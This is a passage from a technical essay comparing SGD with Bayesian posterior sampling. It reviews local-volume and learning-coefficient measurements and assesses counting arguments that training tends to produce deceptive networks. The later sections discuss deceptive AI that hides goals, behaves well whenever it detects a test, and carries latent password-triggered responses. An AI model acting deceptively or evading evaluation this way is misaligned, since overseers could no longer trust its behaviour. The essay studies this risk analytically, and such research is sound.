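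Peleg and Hein drew weights from uniform distributions. A constant density raised to a power is still constant, so cooling leaves the whole posterior over weights unchanged. The 13.5-point gap they found between SGD and guess and check would therefore be the same at any temperature.

With the 0-1 likelihood and a Gaussian prior, cooling can matter only if rescaling the weights changes the labels. It can do so in a network with biases, such as one with a single hidden layer and a bias only on its output. At T = 0.01, all the parameters shrink by a factor of 10. The contribution from the two layers of weights shrinks by a factor of 100, so the bias becomes ten times as large relative to it, and more networks give every input the same label. In tanh networks, smaller weights also produce simpler functions. Ignoring biases, cooling to T = 1/64 would reduce the weight scale from 8 to 1, both of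 which Mingard, Rees and colleagues used.

ResNet-20 has biases, and its shortcut connections carry signals past some of the weights, so rescaling could change its labels too. The cold-posterior effect must therefore come from a graded likelihood, a network without the scaling property, or both. It is not evidence about how cooling would affect the 0-1 posterior of a network with this property.

A graded likelihood can produce the effect even in the two-weight unit. With the logistic loss and a prior variance of 1, the posterior at T = 1 labels (1,1) as + about 62 per cent of the time. As T falls towards zero, w₁ settles near 0.40 and w₂ near 0, so this probability approaches 100 per cent. In that limit, the functions +++ and +−+ each have probability 1/2, and +−− has probability 0. Cooling therefore improves the prediction if + is the correct label.

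### Why SGD need not be sampling a cold posterior

SGD and a cold posterior both favour weights with a low training loss, which is enough to explain why their accuracy can be similar. Wenzel and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 with SGD, ran their sampler from the trained weights for 500 passes, and then switched back to SGD, which returned the network to its original accuracy. Peleg and Hein saw a similar improvement when they ran SGD from exact samples of the 0-1 posterior. These results show that further gradient descent improves posterior samples, but not that SGD reaches solutions in proportion to their probability under any posterior.

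Those probabilities can be very different. Suppose two minima are equally wide and their total training losses differ by 0.01. At T = 1, the posterior gives them almost equal probability. At T = 10^-4, it favours the one with lower loss by a factor of e^100, or about 10^43. SGD would match this only if nearly every run reached that minimum. If a third of the runs end at the other minimum because of their starting weights, SGD is not sampling from that cold posterior, even if both solutions are equally accurate on test data.

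A low-temperature sampler has the same difficulty because it has too little noise to move between minima. In Wenzel and colleagues' small HMC tests, convergence was much worse at low temperatures in networks with two or three layers. In the worst case, 2,500 samples contained about as much information as 189 independent ones. Good predictions at T = 10^-4 on a large network may therefore come from a sampler that stayed near the first minimum it reached.

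The sampler also approaches SGD as T falls, and Wenzel and colleagues show that at T = 0, with a constant step size schedule and no layer adjustments, its updates are exactly those of SGD with momentum. A low-temperature run should therefore resemble an SGD run even if neither samples from the cold posterior. SGD's batch noise has an effective temperature, but as we saw, that noise is generally unequal across directions, so matching its strength to some T would not make SGD sample from the posterior at that temperature.

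In the two-weight unit, the graded posterior doesn't match the training results at any temperature. When training stopped at the first fit, it found +−− three times as often as +−+. Both functions need w₁ positive and w₂ negative, but w₁ has the larger magnitude for +−+ and w₂ has the larger magnitude for +−−. Swapping the two magnitudes pairs each point in one region with a point in the other that has the same prior density. The logistic likelihood is higher at whichever point has the larger w₁, so the graded posterior makes +−+ more likely than +−− at every temperature.

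If training never stops, it produces +++ and +−+ half the time each, just like the cold posterior as T approaches zero. But in training, w₁ grows without limit and w₂ keeps its random starting value, while in the cold posterior w₁ stays near 0.40 and w₂ shrinks to zero. The agreement holds only for these three inputs. On the input (1,−1), every cold sample and every endless training run gives + in the limit. But a run that stops after w₁ reaches 1 gives − whenever w₂ is greater than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time.

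## Estimating prior weight in networks too large to sample

Counting how often each function appears is infeasible for a language model, which gives a probability to every possible next token at every position in a text. Even if we recorded only each model's most likely token at 100 positions, training runs would almost never repeat a function. If two runs agreed at each position 80 per cent of the time, independently, only about one pair in five billion would agree at all 100. Sampling weights at random is even less feasible, because random weights practically never produce a working language model.

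Researchers can start from one trained network and estimate how likely random initialisation would be to produce weights that behave almost identically. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose call this probability the network's local volume. It measures part of the function prior, P(f), if networks with nearly the same outputs count as the same function.

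### Measuring a neighbourhood from the inside

Scherlis and Belrose compare outputs using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average amount by which the trained network's log-probability for a token exceeds the altered network's, over tokens drawn from the trained network's predictions. They usually set the limit at 0.01 nats (units of natural logarithm), so the trained network typically gives those tokens about 1 per cent more probability than the altered network does.

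The neighbourhood contains every weight setting that we can reach from the trained weights in a straight line without exceeding the limit. To measure it, they pick a random direction u, move the weights that way until the divergence reaches the limit, and record the distance r(u). For a network with d weights, the volume is

V = V_d × average over u of r(u)^d

where V_d is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. In two dimensions this is just π times the average squared radius.

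Plain volume can be infinite because some weights, such as those on unused pixels, can take any value without changing the network's behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose therefore count each point in proportion to its density under the initialisation distribution, which turns the volume into a probability. They prefer KL divergence to training loss because a limit on the loss would also include networks that behave differently but perform equally well.

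### Why the simple estimate is far too small

Raising the radius to the power d makes the average depend on extremely rare directions. Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with half its axes of length 1 and half of length 10. It has the same volume as a ball of radius √10, or about 3.16. But nearly every random direction has a large component along the short axes, so it reaches the boundary at a radius of about 1.41. Using that radius gives a volume estimate about 10^352 times too small.

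The estimate is still correct on average, because a few directions that lie almost entirely along the long axes would make up the difference. But those directions are too rare to draw by chance in practice, and drawing a few thousand more directions barely helps.

Preconditioning samples the flat directions more often. It stretches the random directions along the axes where the neighbourhood is long, shrinks them where it is short, and adjusts the formula to account for this. With the right stretching, the ellipsoid above becomes a ball of radius √10, and any single direction gives the exact volume. For large networks, Scherlis and Belrose take the stretching from Adam's running average of each weight's squared gradient, which training already computes.

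Scherlis and Belrose can tell whether a preconditioner helps without knowing the true volume. The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of k is at most 1/k, so a larger estimate is almost certainly better. In a network with 4,810 weights, the Adam version gave much larger estimates than plain sampling. Surprisingly, stretching by the full matrix of curvatures hardly helped, while using only its diagonal worked well. The estimates remain lower bounds in practice, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close they are to the true volume.

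### One in 10 to the power 360 million

For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability is about one in 10^360,000,000, or almost 12 factors of ten per weight. A standard 32-bit number holds only about seven significant digits, and rounding weights to that precision should hardly change what a network does. So the precision the network needs can't explain the whole figure. The rest must come from training moving weights far outside their usual starting range, from the estimate being too low, or from both.

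The figure also depends on the limit. Local volume grew roughly as the limit to the power d/2, so raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.1 nats would multiply the probability by about 10^15,000,000. Comparisons between networks at the same limit are therefore more informative than the absolute number.

During training, Pythia's local volume dropped quickly at first and then declined smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose expected a decline, because the negative logarithm of the volume is the length of a description of the network, and a network that has learned more takes longer to describe. But we can learn little from this about how training selects between networks, because any method that fits more and more of the data, including guess and check, must end up in smaller regions.

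### Networks trained to fail on held-out images

A more relevant test compares two networks that both fit the training data. Scherlis and Belrose trained ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10. They then trained a "poisoned" version whose loss also rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still had a low training loss but generalised worse.

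The poisoned network's final local volume was smaller than the other network's, as the volume hypothesis predicts. This was true even with KL divergence measured only on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other's at around 30,000 steps, when its performance on held-out images also became much worse.

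This helps to explain why ordinary training doesn't produce such networks, but it only compares individual neighbourhoods. The prior probability of generalising badly is the total prior probability of all the neighbourhoods where networks do so. Networks that generalise badly could have smaller neighbourhoods and still fill most of the space if there were enough of them.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of correctly labelled data, then measured the volume of the region around each network where the loss on the same small dataset stayed low. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on more data generalised far better but had much smaller volumes. Their small volumes could explain why training on the small dataset never finds these networks, even though they fit it. The results also show that a large volume doesn't guarantee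 good generalisation.

On two other tasks, modular arithmetic and separating points on interlocking spirals, the order was reversed. Networks trained only on the small dataset had smaller volumes than networks trained on more data, which also fitted the small dataset. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many small regions like the ones training found. That would make the results consistent with the volume hypothesis, but without a way to count regions, this explanation could fit almost any result. They also used directions without the Adam correction, so they may have badly underestimated the volumes.

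Follow-up work at EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose worked, weakened the case for local volume as a general measure of what training tends to produce. The group varied the depth, activation function and weight scale of random networks. It did not find smaller volumes for deeper networks or larger weights, as would be expected if these give more complex functions. The group also trained networks with two different activation functions on modular addition. The two types had similar volumes, but more networks of one type went on to generalise.

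In a later test, EleutherAI tried to use local volume to identify language models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Random changes to the weights affected these models slightly less than the aligned ones, the opposite of what EleutherAI had hoped, and the measure separated the two groups poorly. EleutherAI has no plans to continue this line of research.

### The strong and basin versions of the volume hypothesis

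Scherlis and Belrose call their results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, but say that confirming or refuting any specific version needs more research. They think the strong version, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, is likely false for real networks. They find the weaker basin version, which concerns only the total probability of each low-loss region, more realistic, but it remains open.

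They also suggest that volume could explain why Adam and similar optimisers often generalise worse than plain SGD. Simple functions are common because they occupy more volume in weight space, and these optimisers may partly undo that advantage by adjusting the step size for each weight. If so, the basin version can't be exactly true of both SGD and Adam, since the prior is the same for both.

### The local learning coefficient

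Another approach measures how quickly the volume shrinks as we demand a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a trained network whose average loss is within ε of the network's own. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

apart from a factor that varies more slowly. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). It comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models where many weight settings give the same function. A direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, one in which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and one that has no effect adds nothing. A network with d weights that all matter in the ordinary quadratic way has λ = d/2.

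The two-weight unit, trained by squared error to output 1 on the input (1,0), has λ = 1/2 because its loss, (w₁ − 1)², doesn't depend on w₂. Under the Gaussian prior, the probability of a loss below ε is about 0.48√ε, so making ε 100 times smaller cuts the volume by a factor of ten. If the target is 3 instead of 1, λ is still 1/2, but the probability is about 0.0089√ε, roughly 55 times smaller. The LLC doesn't reflect this difference, which is in the constant c, because it measures only how fast the volume shrinks as ε decreases.

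With enough data, the rate matters more than the constant. For N training examples and two regions A and B with lowest average losses L_A and L_B, the theory gives

log [P(A)/P(B)] ≈ N(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log N

where P is the posterior probability under a graded likelihood. If the losses are equal and B's coefficient is larger by 1, then 10,000 examples favour A by a factor of about 10,000, times a constant that the formula leaves out.

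To estimate λ, researchers run a sampler such as SGLD from the trained weights, with an extra force pulling it back towards them. They then calculate

estimated λ = (average total loss of the samples − total loss of the trained network) / T

where T is the sampling temperature. We saw that a sample's total loss is higher by an average of T/2 for each direction the data determine. Dividing by T leaves 1/2 per direction, which is what that direction adds to λ.

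### Testing the samplers where the answer is known

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. Mathematicians have worked out the exact LLC for these networks, so the estimates can be checked against it. The largest network had about 100 million weights.

Every sampler gave accurate averages at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs broke down numerically at those step sizes. The most reliable sampler was a version of SGLD that rescales each weight's steps, as the optimiser RMSProp does. It worked over a wider range of step sizes and was better at ranking networks by their true LLC. It also failed obviously when the steps were too large, which helps when the true LLC is unknown. However, it overestimated the LLC at less degenerate solutions, where more directions affect the loss.

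No theory explains this success yet. The usual proofs that SGLD converges assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks violate this assumption. Their benchmark is good evidence that samplers can measure local geometry in linear networks. For a small language model, they could only check that the estimates were stable.

### Language models with billions of weights

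In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. One estimate for the largest took about 3.5 hours on a single H200 chip. As an independent check, they rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher LLC needed finer rounding, and the relationship was almost exactly linear over large parts of training. But the LLC and the required precision both rise during training, so a shared trend could account for much of the fit.

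The absolute values are harder to believe, because the estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. Urdshals and colleagues list this as a serious problem, along with the estimates' sensitivity to temperature, which in theory should cancel out. Their estimates were unstable at the one temperature the theory recommends. By contrast, Scherlis and Belrose's volumes for Pythia 31M shrank at a rate of about d/2, or 15 million. They attribute the difference to using KL divergence instead of loss, or to the Gaussian prior. Either way, the two methods measure very different regions around similar models.

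*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives one reason for doubt. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, standard sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the sampler pulled the weights back toward their original values strongly enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull. Ji and colleagues instead varied one component at a time and kept only changes that preserved the predictions. Within that region the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, but the number of directions that counted as determined kept growing as they lowered the temperature, so no single value of λ described the region.

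A forum post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, makes a related objection. The theory's limit assumes that each direction either matters or has exactly no effect. In real networks, the effects often vary gradually from large to tiny, so reaching the limit could take far more data than anyone has. The post argues that the estimates are still useful as measurements at a particular temperature. On this view, we can't expect the right odds from putting them into the formula for log [P(A)/P(B)].

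### Shifting which of two rules training finds

This work comes closest to testing selection in an experiment from Wang and Murfet (2026). *Patterning* trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to judge whether strings of brackets are correctly nested. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, such as ")(", so a network could fit the data either by checking the nesting or just by counting. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because counting gets them all wrong.

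Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one rule more than the other's, then trained 100 networks on each modified dataset. With the original data, average accuracy on the omitted strings was 31 per cent. After they added strings that were almost nested, the LLC rose for networks that checked nesting and hardly changed for those that counted. Accuracy fell to 0.4 per cent, and all 100 networks counted. Adding strings with almost equal counts raised accuracy to 50 per cent. The LLC unexpectedly fell for both rules, but it fell more for nesting, so accuracy still changed in the predicted direction.

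This is evidence that the LLC can help predict which solution training finds. But Wang and Murfet did not calculate the posterior odds of the two rules, so they tested only the direction of the change. Examples that make nesting harder to learn could also steer gradient descent away from it for reasons unrelated to the posterior. Wang and Murfet call the link between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis.

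Both rules label all the added strings correctly, so under a 0-1 likelihood these strings can't change the relative probability of the two exact rules. To explain the shift, either the posterior that matches training must use a graded likelihood, or the added strings ruled out networks that had learned one of the rules imperfectly, or training did not follow a posterior at all.

### What a direct test would need

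A test of proportionality has to compare how often training produces a behaviour with that behaviour's total prior probability. Local volume and the LLC measure the region around a network that training has already found, and neither measures how often training would find it again. In the bracket experiment, the 100 runs give a rough frequency for each rule, but each rule's total prior probability is unknown.

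Adding up neighbourhoods is difficult because the same behaviour can occur in many parts of parameter space. Reordering 1,000 hidden units gives about 10^2,568 copies of a network. That factor is the same for any two networks of the same shape with no duplicate units, so it cancels when we compare them. But two behaviours can also differ in how many distinct implementations they have, and nobody knows how to count those in a large network.

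The estimates would also have to be far more precise. To predict that training finds one behaviour twice as often as another, we would need the difference between their log-probabilities (in base 10) to within about 0.3. For Pythia 31M, the log-probability is about −360 million, so an error of 0.001 per cent in it would put the probability off by 3,600 orders of magnitude.

Scherlis and Belrose propose a way to estimate P_SGD, the probability that training from a random initialisation leads to a given behaviour. The starting weights that lead to that behaviour form its basin of attraction, and P_SGD is the prior probability of the whole basin. They would estimate the probability of the part of the basin near a given initialisation, rather than of the neighbourhood of a trained network. They suggest using the training Jacobian, which describes how small changes in the starting weights alter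 the final ones, but they have not yet tried it.

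## What the gaps mean for arguments that training selects deceptive networks

No method can yet measure how much of a large model's weight space belongs to all the networks that share some behaviour. Arguments that training will probably produce a deceptive network still depend on a guess about that total. Most of them have three premises:

1. Deceptive and non-deceptive networks can fit the training data equally well.
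2. Among the networks that fit, the deceptive ones have more prior weight, because there are more of them or because they are simpler.
3. Training selects networks in proportion to their prior weight.

If all three premises hold, a deceptive network is the likely result. Prior weight here means the probability that randomly drawn starting weights produce a deceptive network. People who make the argument are often less specific, and some count possible goals instead. The posterior-sampling experiments are relevant mainly to the last premise, that training selects networks according to their weight.

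### Who relies on which premise

An early version of the argument comes from Xu (2020), in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* Xu considers a network that has reached zero loss and explicitly pursues the training objective. The objective may be the network's final goal, the network may have a goal that points reliably to whatever the objective turns out to be, or it may deceptively pursue the objective as a means to some other goal. Xu argues that very few goals fit the first two descriptions, which are the honest ones, while a great many would give a network a reason to deceive. A network picked at random would therefore probably be deceptive. Xu expects the same of SGD by default, so anyone who disagrees has to show that SGD systematically favours honest networks. Xu thus assumes from the start that SGD selects each kind of network in proportion to its number, without evidence that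 SGD resembles a random pick.

Hubinger makes the same count but treats it as a measure of simplicity. If almost any goal will do, a description of the network can leave the goal nearly unspecified, which makes the description shorter. Hubinger applies this argument to the case where the path of training matters little, and relies there on the experiments by Mingard and colleagues. To get the premise of equal fit, Hubinger separately assumes that training includes enough adversarial examples to leave only networks that fully understand the objective.

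Carlsmith calls the step from "there are more deceptive networks" to "SGD probably selects one" the strict counting argument, and gives more weight to a "hazy" version. In that version, there seem to be many ways for a network to end up deceptive and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to dismiss it. This argument doesn't need proportional selection, but it yields no specific probability, and Carlsmith describes it as unprincipled and informal. Carlsmith is reluctant to go further because the number of options may not predict which one is selected. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we still know little about where Bob will eat until we know which food he likes.

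Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the inference from number to probability in both versions of the counting argument. They also think the known biases of neural networks make deception less likely, and put the chance that it emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

| | Equal fit | More weight on deceptive networks | Selection in proportion to weight |
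|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Assumes it | Argues for it by counting goals | Takes it as the default |
| Hubinger | Assumes it | Argues for it by counting goals and bits | Assumes it where the path matters little |
| Carlsmith | Doubts it, since deceiving takes extra reasoning | Accepts that more goals lead to deception | Does not assume it |
| Belrose and Pope | Do not dispute it | Reject it | Reject it for counts of goals |

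### Counting functions, programs and goals

Belrose and Pope test the counting argument on a question with a known answer. A network learns to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and each way of assigning sums to the unseen pairs is a different function. Of all the functions that fit the examples, only about one in 10^185,000,000 gets more than half of the remaining pairs right. If training picked among these functions at random, no network would learn to add. Networks do generalise on this task, so training can't be picking functions at random.

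This is a good objection to counting functions equally, but posterior sampling doesn't do that. In the network with seven yes-or-no inputs, the most common function came up vastly more often than it would if all functions were equally likely. A posterior sampler will generalise whenever the functions that generalise have enough prior weight. The success of deep learning is therefore compatible with the third premise, as long as "weight" means a share of weight space.

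Hubinger made a similar objection in the discussion that followed the essay, arguing that functions are the wrong things to count because counting them predicts overfitting, and suggested counting algorithms instead. One way to do this is to feed random bits to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a particular program of n bits has probability 2^(−n), so shorter programs get more weight without a separate assumption that favours them.

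One of the essay's authors replied that gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching over programs of different lengths, so results about Turing machines may not carry over. Hubinger was willing to count over the weights of real networks, but thought we don't understand weight space well enough to do it. The function prior P(f) is such a count. Researchers have estimated it for small classifiers, but not for any network that could have a hidden goal.

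In a system that weights programs by length, number and simplicity are closely related. A later comment on the essay calls them "two sides of the same coin". Suppose a program has a fixed part and 20 further bits that specify its goal. There are then about a million possible goals, each with a weight of one in a million. If exactly one is harmless, the others together are about a million times as likely. Comparing program lengths gives the same ratio, because a program that leaves those 20 bits to chance is 20 bits shorter than one that has to set them all correctly, and is therefore 2^20, or about a million, times as likely.

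Whether such a difference matters depends on how training selects networks. Carlsmith argues that deceptive networks gain very little from having simpler goals. Any capable network will already represent concepts such as honesty, so it needs only a pointer to the concept to have honesty as its goal. If the network has 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), an efficient pointer takes 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion. If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other uses, freeing 50 makes a negligible difference.

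But if training samples in proportion to prior weight, and each extra bit halves that weight, the same 50 bits change the odds by a factor of 10^15. Carlsmith does not assume that SGD selects in proportion to simplicity, so for him the small saving may be unimportant. Someone who accepts proportional selection can't dismiss it so easily, but to get the factor of 10^15 they would still need to show that each extra bit of description length halves the prior weight of a real network. In the experiments on small networks, the rate at which prior weight fell with description length depended on the architecture and the scale of the network's weights.

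Strong selection for simplicity also has an odd consequence, which Carlsmith illustrates with a network trained to collect gold coins. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, and the path of training did not affect the outcome, training should tend to produce a network with that goal, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, partly because he doubts more generally that we can ignore the path.

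*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, uses Bertrand's paradox to show why the choice of measure matters. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how we sample the chord. It is 1/3 if we pick two random endpoints, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

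A critic of the post replies that friendly goals would be rare under almost any process unless someone built very specific information into it. The post's author answers that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution made legs common among such animals. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, which gets weaker as the thing we count gets further from how training works. The two sides now disagree mainly about how strongly training selects, which we can treat as a separate quantity.

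### Adding the gap to the odds

Let D be the deceptive networks that fit the training data and H the other networks that fit. The odds that training produces a deceptive network then satisfy

log [P_SGD(D|S) / P_SGD(H|S)] = log [P_B(D|S) / P_B(H|S)] + log C(D) − log C(H)

where C(D) = P_SGD(D|S) / P_B(D|S), and C(H) is the same ratio for H. C(D) is 2 if training produces deceptive networks twice as often as the posterior does. The equation is true by definition, so it makes no assumption about how training works. Its use is to separate a claim about weight space, in the first term on the right, from a claim about gradient descent, in the last two. The third premise requires C(D) and C(H) to be equal, or at least close.

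The effect of a gap depends on how lopsided the posterior odds are. The table shows what happens if training shifts the odds tenfold in either direction.

| Posterior odds of deception | Probability under the posterior | After a tenfold shift against deception | After a tenfold shift towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99.99999% |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 23% | 97% |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 3% | 77% |
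| 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00001% | 0.001% |

A tenfold gap can reverse a moderate prediction, such as odds of three to one, but it leaves an extreme one almost unchanged, since odds of a million to one would fall only to 100,000 to one.

Training could also produce much larger shifts. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 deceptive goals for every honest one, which puts the log-odds at about 30. If each gradient step can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run may take more than a million. However, this works only if the steps eliminate deceptive goals rather than honest ones. A step that eliminates half of each leaves the odds unchanged, so the number of steps limits how far training could shift the odds between D and H but doesn't show whether it shifts them at all.

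If the likelihood is graded, small differences in fit can change the posterior odds a lot. Suppose deceptive networks' average loss is 0.00001 higher over a million training examples. Their total loss is then 10 higher, which divides their posterior odds by e^10, or about 22,000. Carlsmith expects deceptive networks to have somewhat higher loss, because they have to work out that deceiving is worthwhile and keep checking whether it is time to stop. Hubinger expects them to have lower loss, because a deceptive network applies everything it understands about the training objective, while an honest one may have learned a slightly wrong version of it. These effects can be ignored only if the two kinds of network fit the training data almost exactly equally well.

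### How far could training shift the odds?

Most of the measured gaps are for individual functions. For common functions on the digit task, training and the posterior agreed to within a factor of ten. We can't insert that factor directly into the equation, because D and H would each contain a vast number of functions. If training over-produces some functions and under-produces others for reasons unrelated to deception, the errors largely cancel within each class. C(D) and C(H) would then both be close to 1, even if many individual functions were off by a factor of ten.

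The experiment with random labels shows that errors don't always cancel. About three-quarters of the training runs ended on functions that never appeared in the posterior sample, so the odds of a run ending on one of them were about three to one. We don't know their total posterior probability, because functions that are each too rare to appear in a sample can still have an appreciable combined probability. If the total was 10 per cent, training multiplied the odds of landing on these functions by about 28, and if it was 1 per cent, by about 300. Either factor could reverse odds of three to one, but even the larger would leave odds of a million to one at more than three thousand to one.

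These functions had nothing to do with deception, and some of the shift may come from the infinite-width approximation to the posterior. But the trained networks' higher error rate showed that the shift was systematic. It is therefore reasonable to allow for a shift of this size when training data are noisy, as they often are outside curated benchmarks.

It affects optimistic forecasts in the same way. Belrose and Pope give several reasons why networks might be biased against deception. They say modern deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would be poorly suited to the long chains of reasoning that deception seems to need. They also note that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a deceptive network must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Suppose someone concluded from this that deceptive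 networks have a posterior probability of 0.1 per cent. A 300-fold shift towards deception would raise this to 23 per cent, and a 300-fold shift away from it would lower it to about three in a million. Belrose and Pope don't derive their own estimate from posterior sampling, but anyone who is reassured by the small volume of deceptive networks relies on the same third premise as the people they criticise.

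If the total variation distance between the Bayesian posterior and the distribution of networks that gradient descent produces were 0.02, the probability of any class of networks could differ by at most two percentage points. A posterior probability of 99.9999 per cent for deception could then fall no lower than about 98 per cent. A posterior probability of one in a million could rise to 2 per cent, which is 20,000 times as high. In both cases, the posterior would still correctly predict whether training usually produces a deceptive network. But for a developer who must avoid even one deceptive network, the rise to 2 per cent would matter far more than the fall to 98.

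Good test accuracy doesn't provide much reassurance either. The addition example shows that training avoids the huge number of functions that get ordinary unseen inputs wrong. A deceptive network would get those inputs right, so it belongs with the functions that generalise. To be reassured, we would need evidence that whatever favours generalisation also works against hidden goals.

A commenter on the essay cites more relevant evidence, an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this. An enormous number of strange goals other than "get the coin" must also fit those few extra episodes, yet training did not produce one of them. Another commenter replies that such an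 agent is far too simple to deceive anyone. If a network could plan around its own training, nearly every goal would fit the new episodes too, because the network would fetch the coin whatever its real goal was. The experiment is evidence against the naive counting argument for simple agents, but it doesn't test networks that can plan in this way, for which the premise of equal fit is most plausible.

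### When the path of training matters

Gradient descent has to build a network in small steps, while a posterior sampler can reach any network that fits the training data, however hard it would be to build that way. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which may have failed to produce animals with wheels partly because no workable series of intermediate forms led to them. If similar obstacles exist in weight space, a class of networks could have a large volume and gradient descent would still almost never produce one.

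Hubinger and Hebbar (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a network's behaviour to the details of training. If path dependence is low, we can reason in terms of priors and updates and ignore the order in which the network learns things. If it is high, we may have to work out what the network learns early on, then what it learns given that, and so on to the end of training. Hubinger and Hebbar are mostly agnostic about which is true, and the answer may differ from one training process to another.

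Their definition covers several properties that they guess are correlated, and Carlsmith argues that we should keep these apart. One is that repeating a training run with a new random start gives a different network. Another is that SGD would reach a different network if it could jump straight to a finished one. Only the second property conflicts with posterior sampling, because a perfect posterior sampler would also give a different network on every run, since each run is a new draw.

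Copies of the language model BERT generalised very differently after researchers fine-tuned them on identical data. Hubinger cites this as a sign of high path dependence, but Carlsmith points out that it is compatible with the findings of Mingard and colleagues. In "grokking", a network behaves more or less randomly on new inputs for a long time and then settles on an exact algorithm. Hubinger counts this as evidence that the path doesn't matter, but the need to build things in a certain order may still have determined which algorithm the network settled on. Peleg and Hein's finding that the starting scale affects what training produces is more informative, because the 0-1 posterior stayed the same when the scale changed.

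Arguments about the path training takes are arguments about C(D) and C(H) in the log-odds equation. Xu thinks the path favours deception, because once a network's goal agrees with the training objective in 99 per cent of cases, correcting the rest improves performance little, and progress towards an honest network slows. Meanwhile the network keeps learning about the world, including how training works, because that knowledge helps with many tasks. In an example with made-up learning curves, the network becomes able to deceive at step 125, long before it has a reliable pointer to the objective. After that, its performance no longer depends on improving its goal.

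Hubinger describes a similar scenario, in which a single simple change turns a short-term goal, such as collecting coins in the current episode, into a permanent one. Carlsmith objects that a gradient reflects only the effect of tiny changes. Extending a network's goal over a slightly longer period may not increase its reward at all, if the period is still too short for deception to serve that goal. SGD might then never find the deceptive network, however much volume such networks have. Carlsmith doesn't regard this as decisive, because gradient descent in very high-dimensional spaces often finds routes nobody anticipated.

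If such routes exist, the relative number of deceptive and honest goals matters again. SGD will tend to reach whichever high-reward goal is nearest to the network's current one, and if there are far more deceptive goals than honest ones, the nearest is more likely to be deceptive. Carlsmith gives two replies. The first is that early training has already moved the network towards the intended goal, so some honest goal should be close by. The second is that all deceptive goals may share a demanding requirement, such as caring about the distant future, in which case having many of them doesn't bring any of them nearer. Carlsmith still finds the argument fairly worrying.

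Evidence against posterior sampling can therefore raise or lower someone's estimate of how likely deception is, depending on their reasons for expecting it. It should lower the estimate of someone who relies on the strict counting argument, because it removes a reason to expect deceptive networks. It should raise the estimate of someone who agrees with Carlsmith, who thinks that honest networks would probably be favored in a direct comparison of finished networks because they do less unnecessary reasoning. On that view, the likeliest route to a deceptive network is that training happens to reach a suitable goal early and gets stuck there, which is possible only if the path of training affects the result.

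### Two networks that count as one function

So far we have assumed that the measured gaps apply to deceptive networks, but none of the experiments that compared training with a posterior included a deceptive network, and most of them could not have distinguished one from an honest network. The digit experiment, for example, counted any two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 ordinary images.

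If f stands for such a list of labels, the probability of a deceptive network is

P(D|S) = Σ_f P(f|S) × P(D|f,S)

summed over all the lists. The experiments compared P(f|S) under training and under the posterior. They did not measure P(D|f,S), the probability that a network with those labels is deceptive. Imagine that training and the posterior both give the same list every time, but that 90 per cent of the posterior's networks are deceptive and only 10 per cent of the trained ones. The experiment would report perfect agreement, although the odds of deception would differ by a factor of 81.

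Adding more test inputs would help only if some of them made the deceptive networks behave differently. Such inputs are harder to find than inputs that expose ordinary mistakes, because a deceptive network behaves well whenever it classifies an input as a test.

Training and the posterior can agree on ordinary inputs and differ on others, as the unused pixels showed. A mechanism that stayed inactive throughout training, such as a response to a password that never appeared, might fade under weight decay as the weights on those pixels did, whereas a posterior sample would keep whatever response the prior gave it.

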